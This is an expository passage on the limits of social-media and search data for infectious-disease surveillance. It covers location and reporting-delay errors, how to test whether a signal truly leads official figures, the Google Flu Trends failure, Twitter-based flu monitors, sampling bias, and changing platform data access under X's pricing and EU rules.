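To see how large an outbreak this could hide, suppose 8% of the city's 8.3 million people, or 664,000, had flu that season. There would be one located tweet for roughly every 140 cases. Ten extra tweets in one borough in one week would then represent about 1,400 extra cases, so an outbreak in a school or a nursing home would not show up.

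In practice the counts are even noisier, because news can prompt many people to post at once. Location errors also weaken the signal. The published accuracy of 61% could mean that 39% of the tweets credited to New York came from more than 50 miles away. In that case, if flu doubled only in the city, the weekly count would rise from 137 to 221, an increase of 61% instead of 100%.

Combining four weeks of tweets reduces the chance variation for an average borough to 19%, but a warning that takes a month is not much use for flu. Another option is to include posts about other people's illnesses. *A Review of Social Media Data Utilization* describes a study that did this to get more information about rural areas, where few people post. Researchers then need the sick person's location, which the post may not mention.

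### Home, hospital and place of infection

Hospital records normally include the hospital's address, and often at least the patient's home postcode, but they don't usually show where the patient caught the disease.

A woman who lives in Harrogate and works in Leeds might eat contaminated oysters at a restaurant in Whitby on Saturday. If she goes from work to an emergency department in Leeds on Monday, a map of home addresses would place her illness in Harrogate and a map of hospitals would place it in Leeds. Neither map would place it in Whitby, where the restaurant may still be serving the oysters.

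Whether the patient's home address or the hospital's address is more useful depends on the disease. Home addresses are better for finding a contaminated water supply or an infection that spreads within households. Hospital addresses may reveal an outbreak at a festival, because people who came from all over the country go to the emergency department nearest the festival. But a hospital's patient count can also rise because a nearby hospital has closed or started sending ambulances elsewhere.

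Travel can hide a cluster or make it appear in the wrong place. If 60 wedding guests from 40 towns catch norovirus, a map based on home addresses or Twitter profiles will show only one or two extra cases in most of the towns. If a coach party brings the same infection back from a holiday, the map will show a cluster in a town where nobody caught it. Geotags would help with people who fall ill while still away. However, flu symptoms usually start one to four days after infection, and measles symptoms often take more than a week, so many travellers will be home before they have symptoms to post about. Investigators generally have to ask patients where they have been.

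### Where the boundaries go

Whether a cluster is visible also depends on how the map is divided, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Suppose four districts meet at a market square, and each normally has 9 cases of an illness a week. An outbreak at the market adds 4 cases to each district. Thirteen cases is within the range of chance (9 ± 6), so none of the four districts stands out.

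A circle drawn around the square covers the nearest corner of each district. If the circle normally has 4 cases and all 16 extra cases fall inside it, the count rises to 20, far above the range expected by chance (4 ± 4). The scoring formula of New York's MUSES system gives the circle a score of 16.2 and each district only 0.8.

Moving a circle around until it contains a cluster can mislead, so MUSES also searches randomised data. *A Review of Social Media Data Utilization* describes other software that groups nearby points without preset boundaries, but this software needs precise coordinates, which few posts now have.

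For *Applying GIS and Machine Learning Methods to Twitter Data*, Allen, Tsou and colleagues (2016) collected tweets about flu from within circles around 31 American cities, choosing each radius themselves. To calculate rates, they added up the population of every census tract (a small statistical area) whose centre fell inside the circle. A larger circle would have included more tweets and reduced chance variation, but it would have mixed the city with suburbs where flu might have followed a different course.

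Combining tweets from cities in the same region had mixed results. Tweets from Portland and Seattle had correlations of 0.84 and 0.81 with their region's flu figures, and 0.93 when combined. Philadelphia and Washington had correlations of 0.72 and 0.76, but combining them with Baltimore, which had a correlation of 0.03, gave 0.50.

The researchers read the Baltimore tweets and found many about "fresher's flu", a name for the illnesses that go round when a university term starts. After they adjusted their filter, Baltimore's results were similar to those of other cities. "Fresher's flu" is a mainly British phrase, so some of these tweets may not have come from Baltimore.

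### When did the illness begin?

A post's timestamp shows when its author sent it, which may be days after the illness began. The invented post that opened with "day 3 of this fever" was sent on Tuesday 13 January 2026, so the fever probably began on Sunday 11 January. If the illness was flu, the author most likely caught it between 7 and 10 January. Software can sometimes use a phrase like "day 3" to estimate when the illness began, but in many posts the author says only that they feel terrible.

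Time-zone differences can put a post in the wrong day or week. Twitter records time in UTC, which is five hours ahead of New York in winter, so a tweet sent from New York at 8 p.m. on Saturday is stamped 1 a.m. on Sunday. American flu statistics use weeks that start on Sunday, so a program that doesn't correct for the difference would count the tweet in the following week. Correcting the time requires knowing where the author is, so an error in location can also cause an error in time. Twitter profiles used to have a time-zone field, but Lutsai and Lampert note that Twitter no longer uses it.

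Emergency departments tend to be busiest on Mondays, so a program that compares each day with the one before could flag a false outbreak every week. Comparing Mondays with earlier Mondays, or using weekly totals, avoids most of these false alarms, though public holidays still distort the comparisons.

Missing data can look like a change in illness. Between 11 and 17 October 2012, system failures interrupted Broniatowski and colleagues' collection of health-related tweets but not their general sample of Twitter. They calculated the flu rate by dividing the first by the second, so flu would have seemed to fall, and they left those days out.

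Late hospital records cause a similar false fall in the most recent days. Suppose a city has 200 emergency visits for fever every day. The health department receives 60% of the records by the next morning, 90% by the morning after that and the rest a day later. On Thursday morning its figures look like this:

| Day of visit | Actual visits | Records received by Thursday morning |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 200 | 200 |
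| Tuesday | 200 | 180 |
| Wednesday | 200 | 120 |

Fever seems to have dropped by 40% in two days. The department can correct for late records by dividing each count by the share that has normally arrived by then, which gives 120 / 0.6 = 200 for Wednesday. This works only if the delays stay the same. If a large hospital's connection fails and only 80 of Wednesday's records arrive, the estimate is 133. When the hospital sends its backlog on Friday, a system that counts records by arrival date instead of visit date will show a surge.

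Records can also change after they arrive. A Wednesday visit may first appear with the complaint "fever" and gain a code for a urinary infection two days later. If the system excludes fevers with a known cause, Wednesday's count will then fall. Anyone testing an alarm on past data should therefore use the records as they stood each morning. The finished records contain diagnoses that staff would not have had for days, so using them can make the alarm seem faster and more accurate than it would have been.

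## Does the signal follow real disease, and does it come early?

Social-media posts are worth monitoring only if they improve on what a health agency could work out without them. The agency already knows that flu comes in winter, and its official figures are only a week or two old. A count of posts can therefore rise and fall with those figures without giving the agency any new information.

### What a fair test needs

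Researchers normally test a signal against a reference, such as the weekly share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness (ILI). The reference has to be independent of the posts, because a comparison with a second program's reading of the same tweets would show only whether the two programs agree.

The signal also has to be reliable. *The Reliability of Tweets as a Supplementary Method of Seasonal Influenza Surveillance* (Aslam, Tsou and colleagues, 2014) used tweets containing "flu" posted around 11 American cities in the winter of 2013–14. A classifier picked out the tweets by people who were probably ill. Five of the cities had two sets of official figures for influenza-like illness, one from volunteer clinics and one from emergency departments.

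| City | Correlation with clinics | Correlation with emergency departments |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Chicago | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Cleveland | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Columbus | −0.24 | 0.87 |
| San Diego | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Tweets from Columbus looked useless when compared with clinic figures, probably because the clinic figures were unreliable. The city has more than 800,000 residents, but usually no more than two clinics reported. Researchers should still choose the reference before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick the one that makes their method look best.

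Researchers also need to test the model on data from after they built it. If they chose their search terms to fit the past five winters, those winters can't show whether the terms will work in the sixth.

Finally, there has to be a simple baseline to beat. The obvious one uses only old official figures:

this week's illness ≈ a + b × (official figure from two weeks ago)

The rival model adds the posts:

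this week's illness ≈ a + b × (official figure from two weeks ago) + c × (this week's posts)

Researchers estimate a, b and c from past seasons, then compare the two models' errors in a new season. If the second model's error is no smaller, the posts did not improve the predictions. In the follow-up study of American military sites, predictions that used both tweets and past illness figures were better than those that used past illness figures alone.

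Mellor, Tang and colleagues at the UK Health Security Agency recommend this kind of comparison in *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* (2026). In one of their two COVID-19 examples, insurance claims, online symptom surveys and Google searches each improved forecasts of cases. In the other, case reports did not consistently improve forecasts of hospital admissions, even though people normally test positive before they are admitted.

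### Why two winter curves match

These are invented figures for eight weeks from the start of a winter. The first row shows doctor visits for flu and the second shows searches for high-school basketball, on arbitrary scales.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu visits | 10 | 12 | 20 | 22 | 30 | 32 | 40 | 42 |
| Basketball searches | 10 | 13 | 15 | 22 | 27 | 30 | 38 | 45 |
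| Change in flu visits | | +2 | +8 | +2 | +8 | +2 | +8 | +2 |
| Change in searches | | +3 | +2 | +7 | +5 | +3 | +8 | +7 |

The first two rows have a correlation of 0.98 because both rise through the winter. But the correlation between the two rows of changes is exactly zero, so knowing that basketball searches jumped this week would not help anyone guess whether flu visits had jumped too.

Comparing changes is therefore a harder test, but it may still be too easy over a whole season. Flu visits and basketball searches both mostly rise before the flu peak and fall after it, so even their weekly changes will be somewhat correlated. Analysts can deal with this by taking differences twice. If visits go from 30 to 40 to 45, the changes are +10 and +5, and the change in the change is −5. This leaves mainly the irregular part of the epidemic, such as a sudden jump or an early slowdown, which a seasonal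 curve cannot reproduce. The Weibo influenza study took differences only once, so the shared seasonal shape may account for some of its correlation.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, the best-known failure in this field, used Google searches instead of posts to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness (ILI). Searches are ambiguous in much the same way as posts, since someone who looks up "flu symptoms" may be ill, worried or just curious about the news.

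*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) explains how the first version of Google Flu Trends worked. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official data points and kept the terms that matched best. With so many candidates, some will match by chance. If only one term in 100,000 did so, there would be 500 such terms, far more than the 45 or so in the final model. The engineers noticed that searches about high-school basketball matched the flu data very well, and removed such terms by hand.

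Lazer and colleagues think this should have been a warning. They describe the result as "part flu detector, part winter detector". The first version completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived outside winter.

Google updated the model that year, but the new version had the opposite problem. In the 2011–12 season its estimates were more than 50% too high. In February 2013 *Nature* reported that Google's estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the official figure. The model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

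A simple baseline would have been hard to beat even with a better model than Google's. Lazer and colleagues compared Google's estimates with a projection based on older official figures and the time of year, then with a model that combined the two.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older official figures and the season | 0.311 |
| Both, corrected for Google's recent errors | 0.232 |

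Even projections from the health agency's three-week-old figures, made without search data, were more accurate than Google's estimates.

The combined model in the last row had about half Google's error and a quarter less error than the official figures alone, so the searches did contain useful information. The model corrected Google's estimates by using patterns in their errors. If an estimate was too high one week, it was probably too high the next, and the size of the error varied with the season. Google could have used the official figures to correct its estimates throughout those two years.

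Researchers disagree somewhat about why the estimates were so high. Chen and colleagues, who ran the Weibo study, mainly blame news coverage for making healthy people search for flu. Broniatowski and colleagues also cite media attention. Lazer and colleagues accept that a media panic may have contributed in the winter of 2012–13, but point out that it can't explain more than two years of overestimates. They also note that the 2009 model had withstood earlier scares over bird flu and swine flu.

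They suspect that changes to Google's own search engine caused the model's errors. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone with a cold might then click through to flu searches they would not have thought of themselves. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, correlated closely with the model's errors.

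This evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published its list of terms and outsiders could not rerun the model. The timing fits, though, and both explanations could be partly right. The remedy depends on which matters more. A better classifier might remove much of the effect of news, but it would do little about a search engine that prompts sick people to search differently.

Google announced further changes to Flu Trends in October 2013. Lazer and colleagues evaluated its performance over the following winter in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*.

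### A Twitter system in a live flu season

Broniatowski and colleagues ran a Twitter-based flu monitor in the winter of 2012–13, while Google's estimates were going wrong. They had built it before the season began, using labelled tweets from earlier seasons, so they could not tailor it to the epidemic it would measure.

The system started with tweets containing any of 269 health-related keywords and passed them through three classifiers in turn.

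| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tweet about health? | 90% | 32% |
| Is it about flu? | 67% | 87% |
| Does it report an infection? | 74% | 87% |

The first classifier discarded about two-thirds of the relevant tweets. If the three classifiers made unrelated mistakes, only about a quarter of genuine reports would have passed all three. A steady loss lowers the curve without changing its shape, so this is less of a problem than it might seem. The researchers then divided the weekly count by the number of tweets in a random sample of all Twitter, which avoids the problem of using flu-related tweets as the denominator.

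The national results were compared with official figures for influenza-like illness (ILI). New York City's health department blindly evaluated the city results against its own emergency-department visits for ILI. Both evaluations used a simple count of tweets with flu keywords as the baseline.

| Test | Infection tweets | Keyword count |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, United States | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Correlation, New York City | 0.88 | 0.72 |
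| Direction right in weeks of large change, United States | 11 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| Correlation after differencing twice, United States | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The classifiers made the count less sensitive to news coverage. The keyword count jumped after the CDC issued a press release about flu on 3 December, when news outlets ran epidemic stories around New Year, and when the CDC held a press conference about bird flu in China on 5 April. The infection count rose only slightly or not at all on these occasions.

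The last row of the table supports using tweets but not necessarily classifiers. A correlation of 0.82 after differencing twice means that the tweets followed the epidemic's irregular ups and downs in addition to its general winter shape. But the keyword count did almost as well as the classifier, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is a little surprising, since differencing makes sudden news spikes more prominent and should have lowered the keyword count's correlation. Perhaps the keyword count's main weakness was a slower drift in how much people talked about flu, which differencing removes.

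However, the study covered only one season, with about 35 weekly figures, and a few extreme weeks can dominate a correlation based on so few points. The researchers also compared their system with keywords but not with official figures from a week or two earlier, the baseline that had beaten Google. The study is good evidence that the tweets followed real illness, but it doesn't show how much they would have added to the data the CDC already had.

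The improvement from classifiers also looks less certain in the 11-city study. In Chicago, for example, the correlation with emergency visits rose from 0.51 for all flu tweets to 0.80 for those the classifier accepted. Aslam and colleagues report this and similar gains as highly significant, but they appear to have treated every tweet as a separate observation. The study had only about 22 weeks of data, so even a gain of that size could be due to chance.

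### Two kinds of early

Broniatowski and colleagues also found that tweets rose and fell in the same weeks as doctor visits, not earlier, both nationally and in New York. But the tweets were available up to two weeks before the official national figures, so someone following them could have known sooner what was happening.

People often use "lead" both for a signal that reveals a peak before the official figures do and for one that peaks before the visits themselves. Suppose flu visits peak in the second week of January, and the agency publishes that week's figure at the end of the month. Tweets that peak in the same week could reveal the peak about two weeks sooner, but by then the patients are already at the doctor's. Tweets that peak a week before the visits would give clinics time to prepare.

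Faster reporting can also give an agency the first kind of early warning. A health department that receives emergency-department records within 24 hours would gain at most a day from tweets that rise and fall with emergency visits, as they did in New York. Only an agency that has to wait for the weekly report gets the two-week advantage.

The second kind requires people to post before they seek care. Mellor and colleagues suggest that researchers draw the chain of events for one patient and work out how long each step takes. If patients post on the first day of illness and see a doctor two days later, as in the CDC's food-poisoning example, posts should lead visits by about two days, which would barely show in weekly figures. If posts about sore throats led visits for sore throats by three weeks, the lead would need some other explanation.

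The two sources may cover different people. If flu spreads among students before it reaches their grandparents, young people's posts will rise before older people's hospital admissions. That could be a useful warning, but visits by young patients might give the same one, and this warning would fail in a year when older people fell ill first.

One figure can also lead another because the two count different things. New hospital admissions always peak before the number of occupied beds, because patients stay for several days. This lead is a result of arithmetic, and the admissions contain no extra information about the epidemic. Similarly, a count of people who say they have just fallen ill will peak before a count of everyone who is still ill.

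Mellor and colleagues distinguish three kinds of lead, each harder to establish than the one before.

| Lead | What the researchers have to show |
|---|---|
| Association | In past data, the signal lines up with later illness |
| Predictive | Adding the signal improves forecasts for a period that the model has not seen |
| Operational | It still does so with only the data available on the day |

Posts can rise before hospital admissions without giving health staff an earlier chance to act. Suppose posts appear to lead admissions by 14 days. Collecting and classifying them takes three days, and averaging the noisy daily counts over the past 21 days delays the curve by about 10 more. That leaves about one day, and nobody is likely to act on a rise until it has lasted longer than that.

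Researchers studying an outbreak afterwards can avoid this delay by including later data in the average, as the Weibo study did, but staff tracking it in real time cannot.

### Leads found in hindsight

Many published studies report that the signal comes early. Liscano, Anillo Arrieta and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 studies in *Early Warning of Infectious Disease Outbreaks Using Social Media and Digital Data* and found leads of a few days to several weeks, often with correlations above 0.8. In one study, news reports came an average of 43 days before official alerts. But two seasonal curves can easily correlate above 0.8, and the reported lead depends heavily on how the researchers looked for it.

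In *Geosocial Media's Early Warning Capabilities Across US County-Level Political Clusters* (2025), researchers shifted a series of COVID-19 posts forward by between 7 and 42 days and kept the shift that gave the highest correlation with cases, separately for each epidemic wave and each group of counties. Because the smallest shift was 7 days, the procedure would have found a lead of at least a week even if posts and cases had moved together. The researchers say that the correlation matters more than the length of the shift, but a health department would still need to know the right shift before the wave arrived. A better test would check whether the shift chosen for one wave also worked in the next.

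Aslam and colleagues used a simpler method, looking at when each curve peaked. Boston was the only city they studied where tweets peaked before illness. It also had some of the weakest correlations in the study, so the early peak may well have been noise.

Recent work on hospital text has the same gap. *Integrated Deep Learning Surveillance of Unknown Pathogens with Pandemic Potential* (2026) describes a system that reads chest-imaging text to find clusters of unexplained pneumonia. In simulated surveillance, its predicted case numbers had a correlation of 0.901 with the true ones. The researchers acknowledge that this does not show that the system gives early warning, which would still require checking whether its predictions rise before cases do, or testing it on outbreaks as they happen.

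A systematic review from November 2026, *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, covers a wider range of warning systems and describes the evidence for earlier detection as qualitative. In one of its better examples, ambulance dispatch data, rather than posts or clinical notes, revealed respiratory outbreaks about 18 days before public health investigators recognised them.

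The meaning of "early" isn't obvious for an alert about a single outbreak, as opposed to a weekly index. Researchers often count the days between the alert and the official announcement. *Early Detection Intervals for Evaluating Event-Based Surveillance System* (Shen, AbdelMalik and colleagues, 2026) reports that in past evaluations of systems that scan news and social media, results ranged from one day late to 20 days early. This measure makes an alert look earlier when the official announcement is slow. It also counts a false alarm as early detection if the alarm happens to come before an unrelated outbreak.

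Shen and colleagues instead propose a window that opens when genetic evidence first places the pathogen in a country and closes when routine case counts rise detectably. An alert before the window opens is probably about something else, and one after it closes adds little. For the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, the median window across 117 countries was 28 days, which would have been a useful amount of time.

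However, the window depends on good laboratories. In low-income countries the median was only 16 days, perhaps partly because they sequence fewer samples and so find the first evidence later. The method also needs outbreaks that somebody has already studied closely, and most local outbreaks of stomach illness never get that attention.

### A stomach bug near Seattle

In the summer of 2026, a team in Washington, D.C., used social media to look for outbreaks as they happened. Georgetown University's *Health Security Operations Center* (2026) describes the team as a non-governmental centre that collects and interprets health data to support public health authorities. The team started work in May, ahead of the men's football World Cup in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Its director, Rebecca Katz, had concluded that official preparations were less extensive than she expected.

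The centre combined wastewater tests, health records without names, weather data and public posts. CIDRAP News' *Ad hoc organization relies on creativity, 'scrappy' funding to monitor public health* (2026) reports that 22 people worked there, paid from research funds and donations, and that several companies gave their data for free. Katz recalled in The Star's *Health experts to screen US wastewater for disease outbreaks during World Cup* (2026) that officials had once located an outbreak of stomach illness from online chatter about a sudden rise in toilet-paper sales.

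The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina ran the social-media side. She noticed an unusual number of people in the Seattle area talking about stomach symptoms, some on Reddit. She alerted the centre's wastewater specialists, who found what she called "a very big spike of adenovirus". Some adenoviruses cause vomiting and diarrhoea, while others mainly cause colds and sore throats. The team then told the local and state health departments, which Jetelina described to CIDRAP News as very responsive. In WUSF's *The public health team watching the World Cup* (2026), she said the information had helped the state with its operations and communications.

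This is a sensible way to use posts. The centre needed them only to indicate where to look, and could then check them against wastewater data, which do not depend on what people say online. It did not have to estimate how many people were ill or train a model on past seasons. Checking took little extra work because the centre already had the wastewater data.

It is harder to say whether the posts gave an early warning. The public accounts don't give the number of posts, the usual number for Seattle in June, or the dates when the posts and the virus began to rise. If virus levels in the wastewater had been rising for a week, the specialists might have noticed without Reddit. The health departments may also have known already.

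Other evidence gives only a rough idea of the timing. In her 16 June newsletter, *Joy is contagious*, Jetelina (2026) listed heat, measles and the public's own worries as three World Cup signals to watch. By 18 June a medical news site had a headline about Reddit chatter and a virus surge in a host city. On 1 July the hospital Seattle Children's, in its *Viral Update* (2026), reported "a bump in adenovirus positivity" among its patients and said it was too early to tell whether this was chance or the start of a trend. The bulletin came about two weeks after the headline, but its date does not show when the bump began.

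The hospital's report also gives reason to doubt that adenovirus caused the illness discussed on Reddit. It listed adenovirus with the respiratory viruses and reported that norovirus and rotavirus, two very common causes of vomiting and diarrhoea, were still at high levels. Either could have prompted many of the Reddit posts. A later bulletin from Seattle Children's reported that by 5 August adenovirus was at a moderate level and the two stomach viruses were declining. Adenovirus could still be the cause, and a children's hospital sees only some of a city's patients, but the match between the posts and the wastewater could be a coincidence.

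Such coincidences are fairly common. Suppose a laboratory tests wastewater for six causes of stomach illness, and each is unusually high in one week out of 20. If they vary independently, at least one will be high in about 26% of weeks, so roughly a quarter of baseless rumours would seem to have laboratory support.

Judging the method also requires knowing about the other leads. Georgetown University reports 68 briefings, 34 situation reports and more than 1,200 recipients over the summer, but not how many online signals the team followed up or how many of those proved false. An earlier version of the same summary gave only one key finding, that the United States had confirmed more than 335 measles cases during the tournament. A single success would be remarkable if the team had followed two leads, but might be no better than chance if it had followed 200. An assessment would also need to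 count the outbreaks that the posts failed to reveal.

An uncertain warning can still be useful if the response to it is minor. Ethan Booker, an emergency physician in Washington, D.C., told WUSF that knowing what is circulating nearby affects whether he puts on a mask before he has any test results, and whether a patient with a cough can go back to the waiting room. He would lose very little if the warning were wrong, but closing a restaurant or cancelling a match on the same evidence would be much harder to defend.

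Katz hopes to keep the centre running for the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics. She told CIDRAP News that the team is building "a library of case studies in real time" because there is little guidance on how to respond to wastewater signals. The team could also use this library to answer some of the questions about social media if it recorded each online signal on the day it appeared, before anyone had looked at the wastewater, and kept the entries for signals that were never confirmed.

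## Whose illnesses are missing, and what happens when a source changes?

A sick person appears in a count of posts only if they use the platform and write publicly about being ill in a language and wording the software can read. Each of these conditions excludes some groups more than others. Emergency-department data also leave people out, since most people with flu never go to hospital.

### Who is in the data

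The figures below on Twitter and Influenzanet come from the 2020 review by Aiello and colleagues. Influenzanet asks volunteers in ten European countries to report their symptoms online. The figures on newer networks come from *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (Salathé and Mohanty, 2025).

| Source | Reach | Who is over-represented |
|---|---|---|
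| Twitter in the United States, about 2019 | About 22% of adults | People aged 30–44, city dwellers, people with higher incomes and more education |
| Twitter users who turned on geolocation | 1–2% of users | Men over 40 |
| Influenzanet | Volunteers | Women, the middle age groups, people with higher incomes, people without asthma or diabetes |
| Threads, Bluesky and Mastodon, 2025 | 2% of people or fewer for news, worldwide | On Mastodon, early on, academics and open-source enthusiasts; on Bluesky, people on the political left |

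The people most likely to die of an infection, such as the very old and the poor, are scarce in all of these sources. Influenzanet asks people directly about their health, but it has the same problem because healthier and richer people volunteer. The gaps are probably wider in poorer countries, where *Social Media as a Tool for Public Health* (Okebalama, Eke and colleagues, 2026) lists unreliable internet access, limited digital literacy and uneven ownership of devices as barriers.

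Platform users are more willing to post about some diseases than others. Aiello and colleagues suggest that people who fear being tracked may avoid searching for stigmatised conditions, and these people would presumably be even less willing to post about them. A team that searches for "fever" in posts from Leeds will also miss people who post in Urdu or Polish. LLMs make this easier to fix, since one model can classify posts in many languages, but somebody still has to collect those posts and check the results.

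Emergency-department notes cover a different mix of people than social-media posts do. The patients include small children and frail older people who would never post, along with people who have no regular doctor. Emergency departments see few people with mild illness, especially those who live far away, fear the bill or can easily see a family doctor. The mix of patients can also change quickly. If 50 of a hospital's 1,000 weekly visits are for fever, the share is 5%. If people with other complaints start avoiding the hospital and make 300 fewer visits, the share rises to 7.1% with no increase in fever visits.

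### Is a stable sample enough?

Salathé and Mohanty argue that disease monitoring needs only "a consistent proxy indicator of disease activity", not a representative sample. If the same share of sick people, say one in 1,000, posts about being ill every week, the count of posts will follow the epidemic exactly, even if those people differ from the rest of the sick. The Twitter monitor of 2012–13 supports this argument, since it tracked national flu closely using a sample that leaned towards young, urban people.

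The argument's two weak points are its assumptions that the share of sick people who post stays constant and that the epidemic affects groups inside and outside the sample at the same time.

Suppose a platform has a million users. Half of them are talkative and post 4 illness reports per 1,000 users each week, while the others post 1. The overall rate is 2.5 per 1,000. If half the talkative users then leave for a rival network, the rate among the remaining users falls by 20% to 2.0, although nobody's health has changed. Dividing by the number of active users doesn't correct for this, because the people who left posted more illness reports than average. If illness reports per user rose by 25% at the same time, the overall rate would stay at 2.5.

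People who left Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in late 2022 chose their new networks partly along political lines, according to research that Salathé and Mohanty cite. They warn that vaccine misinformation could now spread widely on one platform and be absent from another, so a researcher who watches only one might miss it.

Detection is also weak when an outbreak starts among people who are not in the sample. In this invented example, 1,000 sick young adults produce 8 posts and 1,000 sick older people produce 0.4.

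| Week | Young adults ill | Older people ill | Total ill | Expected posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 42 |
| Illness doubles among the young | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 82 |
| Illness doubles among the old | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 44 |
| Illness moves from young to old | 2,500 | 12,500 | 15,000 | 25 |

An extra 5,000 cases among young adults almost doubles the number of posts, but the same increase among older people adds only two, too few to distinguish from chance. In the last row, posts fall by 40% while cases rise by 50%, and most of the patients are now at an age when flu is more dangerous.

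Survey researchers adjust for uneven samples by weighting, which means counting each person from an under-represented group several times. This can work surprisingly well even when the sample is unrepresentative. Aiello and colleagues describe a study that used polls of Xbox players to predict the 2012 US presidential election after weighting by age, sex, race and party. To weight social-media posts this way, researchers would first have to guess each author's age, perhaps from their name.

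Weighting also magnifies chance variation. In the example, each older person's post would have to count 20 times as much as a young person's. An ordinary week has only two posts from older people, so two more by chance would look like a doubling of illness among them. Weighting can't correct for a group that doesn't post at all. Aiello and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how far the shortage of very young and very old people distorts flu estimates from internet data.

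### The end of free Twitter data

A sample also changes when the data's owner changes the rules for access. Most social-media studies in this field relied on Twitter because it offered free data through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. The Japan Times (2023) reports that the most important research tool provided about 10 million tweets a month. In February 2023 Twitter told researchers that free academic access would end.

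The new prices were far beyond most research budgets. According to Nieman Lab, enterprise access cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month, while a $100 plan allowed only 10,000 tweets. Salathé and Mohanty suggest that platforms across the industry closed off data because posts had become valuable for training AI models and because platforms had grown more cautious about privacy after the Cambridge Analytica scandal at Facebook.

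The most widely quoted measure of the damage is that about 60% of Twitter-based projects stalled, ended or moved to other platforms. It comes from a survey answered by 168 research groups, which Megan Brown described in a conference talk and Bruns (2024) recorded in a set of notes, *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API*. More than half of the researchers also cancelled projects because they feared that Twitter or Musk would sue them. CJR's *What happened to academic research on Twitter* (2023) reports over 100 affected projects, based on a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. Both figures may have the bias this section describes, since researchers who had lost a project had more reason to answer. But the effect was clearly large, and dashboards and public datasets that depended on a steady supply of tweets could not continue.

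### What the platforms allow now

X, formerly Twitter, has since dropped its flat monthly plans. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, recorded the change in April 2026. X charges $0.005 for each post and limits pay-per-use customers to 3 million posts a month, which would cost $15,000. Anyone who needs more has to buy an enterprise plan.

At half a cent per tweet, a small study is affordable again. Collecting the 115,214 COVID-19 tweets that Xie and colleagues had annotators label would cost about $576. The 10.7 million tweets in the British asthma study would cost $53,500 and take nearly four months to collect. Culotta's 570 million tweets would cost $2.85 million and take almost 16 years.

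| Platform | Cost | What researchers can collect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $0.005 per post | Up to 3 million posts a month without an enterprise plan | Large samples are expensive |
| Reddit | Free for approved research | Posts and comments | Searches return only some of the matching posts; no filter for location or language |
| Bluesky | Free | All public posts, almost immediately | Few users; no location filter |
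| Mastodon | Free | Posts from individual servers | Few users; each server sets its own rules |

The Reddit and Bluesky entries come from tests by NetLab, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ). In NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, testers searched for every post containing "brexit", sorting first by relevance and then by date. The two searches returned different numbers of posts, with little overlap, although sorting should have changed only the order. A health team that searched Reddit for "vomiting" could therefore see its count change because Reddit had adjusted the ranking.

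Collecting new posts as they appear works better. NetLab gathered more than 10,000 in two hours, but none from before the collection started, so a team that begins after hearing about an outbreak will have no reliable baseline to compare it with. Reddit also runs a separate research programme, still in beta testing. *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!*, by Reddit's project partner OpenMined, mentions dozens of participants and includes health information among their topics.

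Bluesky is the most open of the four. NetLab UFRJ's *Bluesky* reports that anyone with an account can collect all public posts without special approval. In August 2026 Bluesky (2026) announced a new version of its live data stream with a replay function, which could help a team recover from an interruption. Mastodon consists of thousands of independent servers, so no single company can close it to researchers. But some servers forbid data mining without consent, and a team that respects this will lose whole communities from its sample.

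### What the EU rules have delivered

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, to share data with researchers. To get public data, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and request only what they need to study "systemic risks" (European Commission, 2025).

That last condition could exclude some disease surveillance. A study of how a platform spreads vaccine misinformation would probably qualify, but a weekly count of people with flu might not, because the platform didn't cause their illness.

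In December 2025 the European Commission fined X for breaking the Digital Services Act. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains that X had delayed applications, set tight quotas and blocked researchers from scraping (copying posts directly from its web pages). The Commission rejected X's narrow reading of systemic risk, which may help health researchers a little. It also confirmed that platforms cannot use prices to restrict eligible research.

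X has now promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop forbidding them to scrape it. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 16 July, gives the company six months to do this. An advisory board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient overall, mainly because its audit measures were weak.

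Access to platforms' internal data has moved more slowly. Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reports that researchers submitted almost 50 applications between October 2025 and May 2026, none of which had yet led to access. In September the researcher Katrin Weller told a conference that regulators still hadn't approved any, according to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Few researchers had gained access to public data either. Each platform requires a separate application, so combining several platforms to reduce bias requires more paperwork.

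### The Mastodon pilot

Salathé and Mohanty propose that researchers move to decentralised networks, such as Mastodon and Bluesky, and use LLMs to extract more information from the smaller number of posts. To show that this is feasible, they collected more than 90 million public Mastodon posts between September 2023 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o mini to label each post's sentiment, emotions and main topic, and to identify posts about health. They also used it to label whether each health post described a personal experience or discussed health policy.

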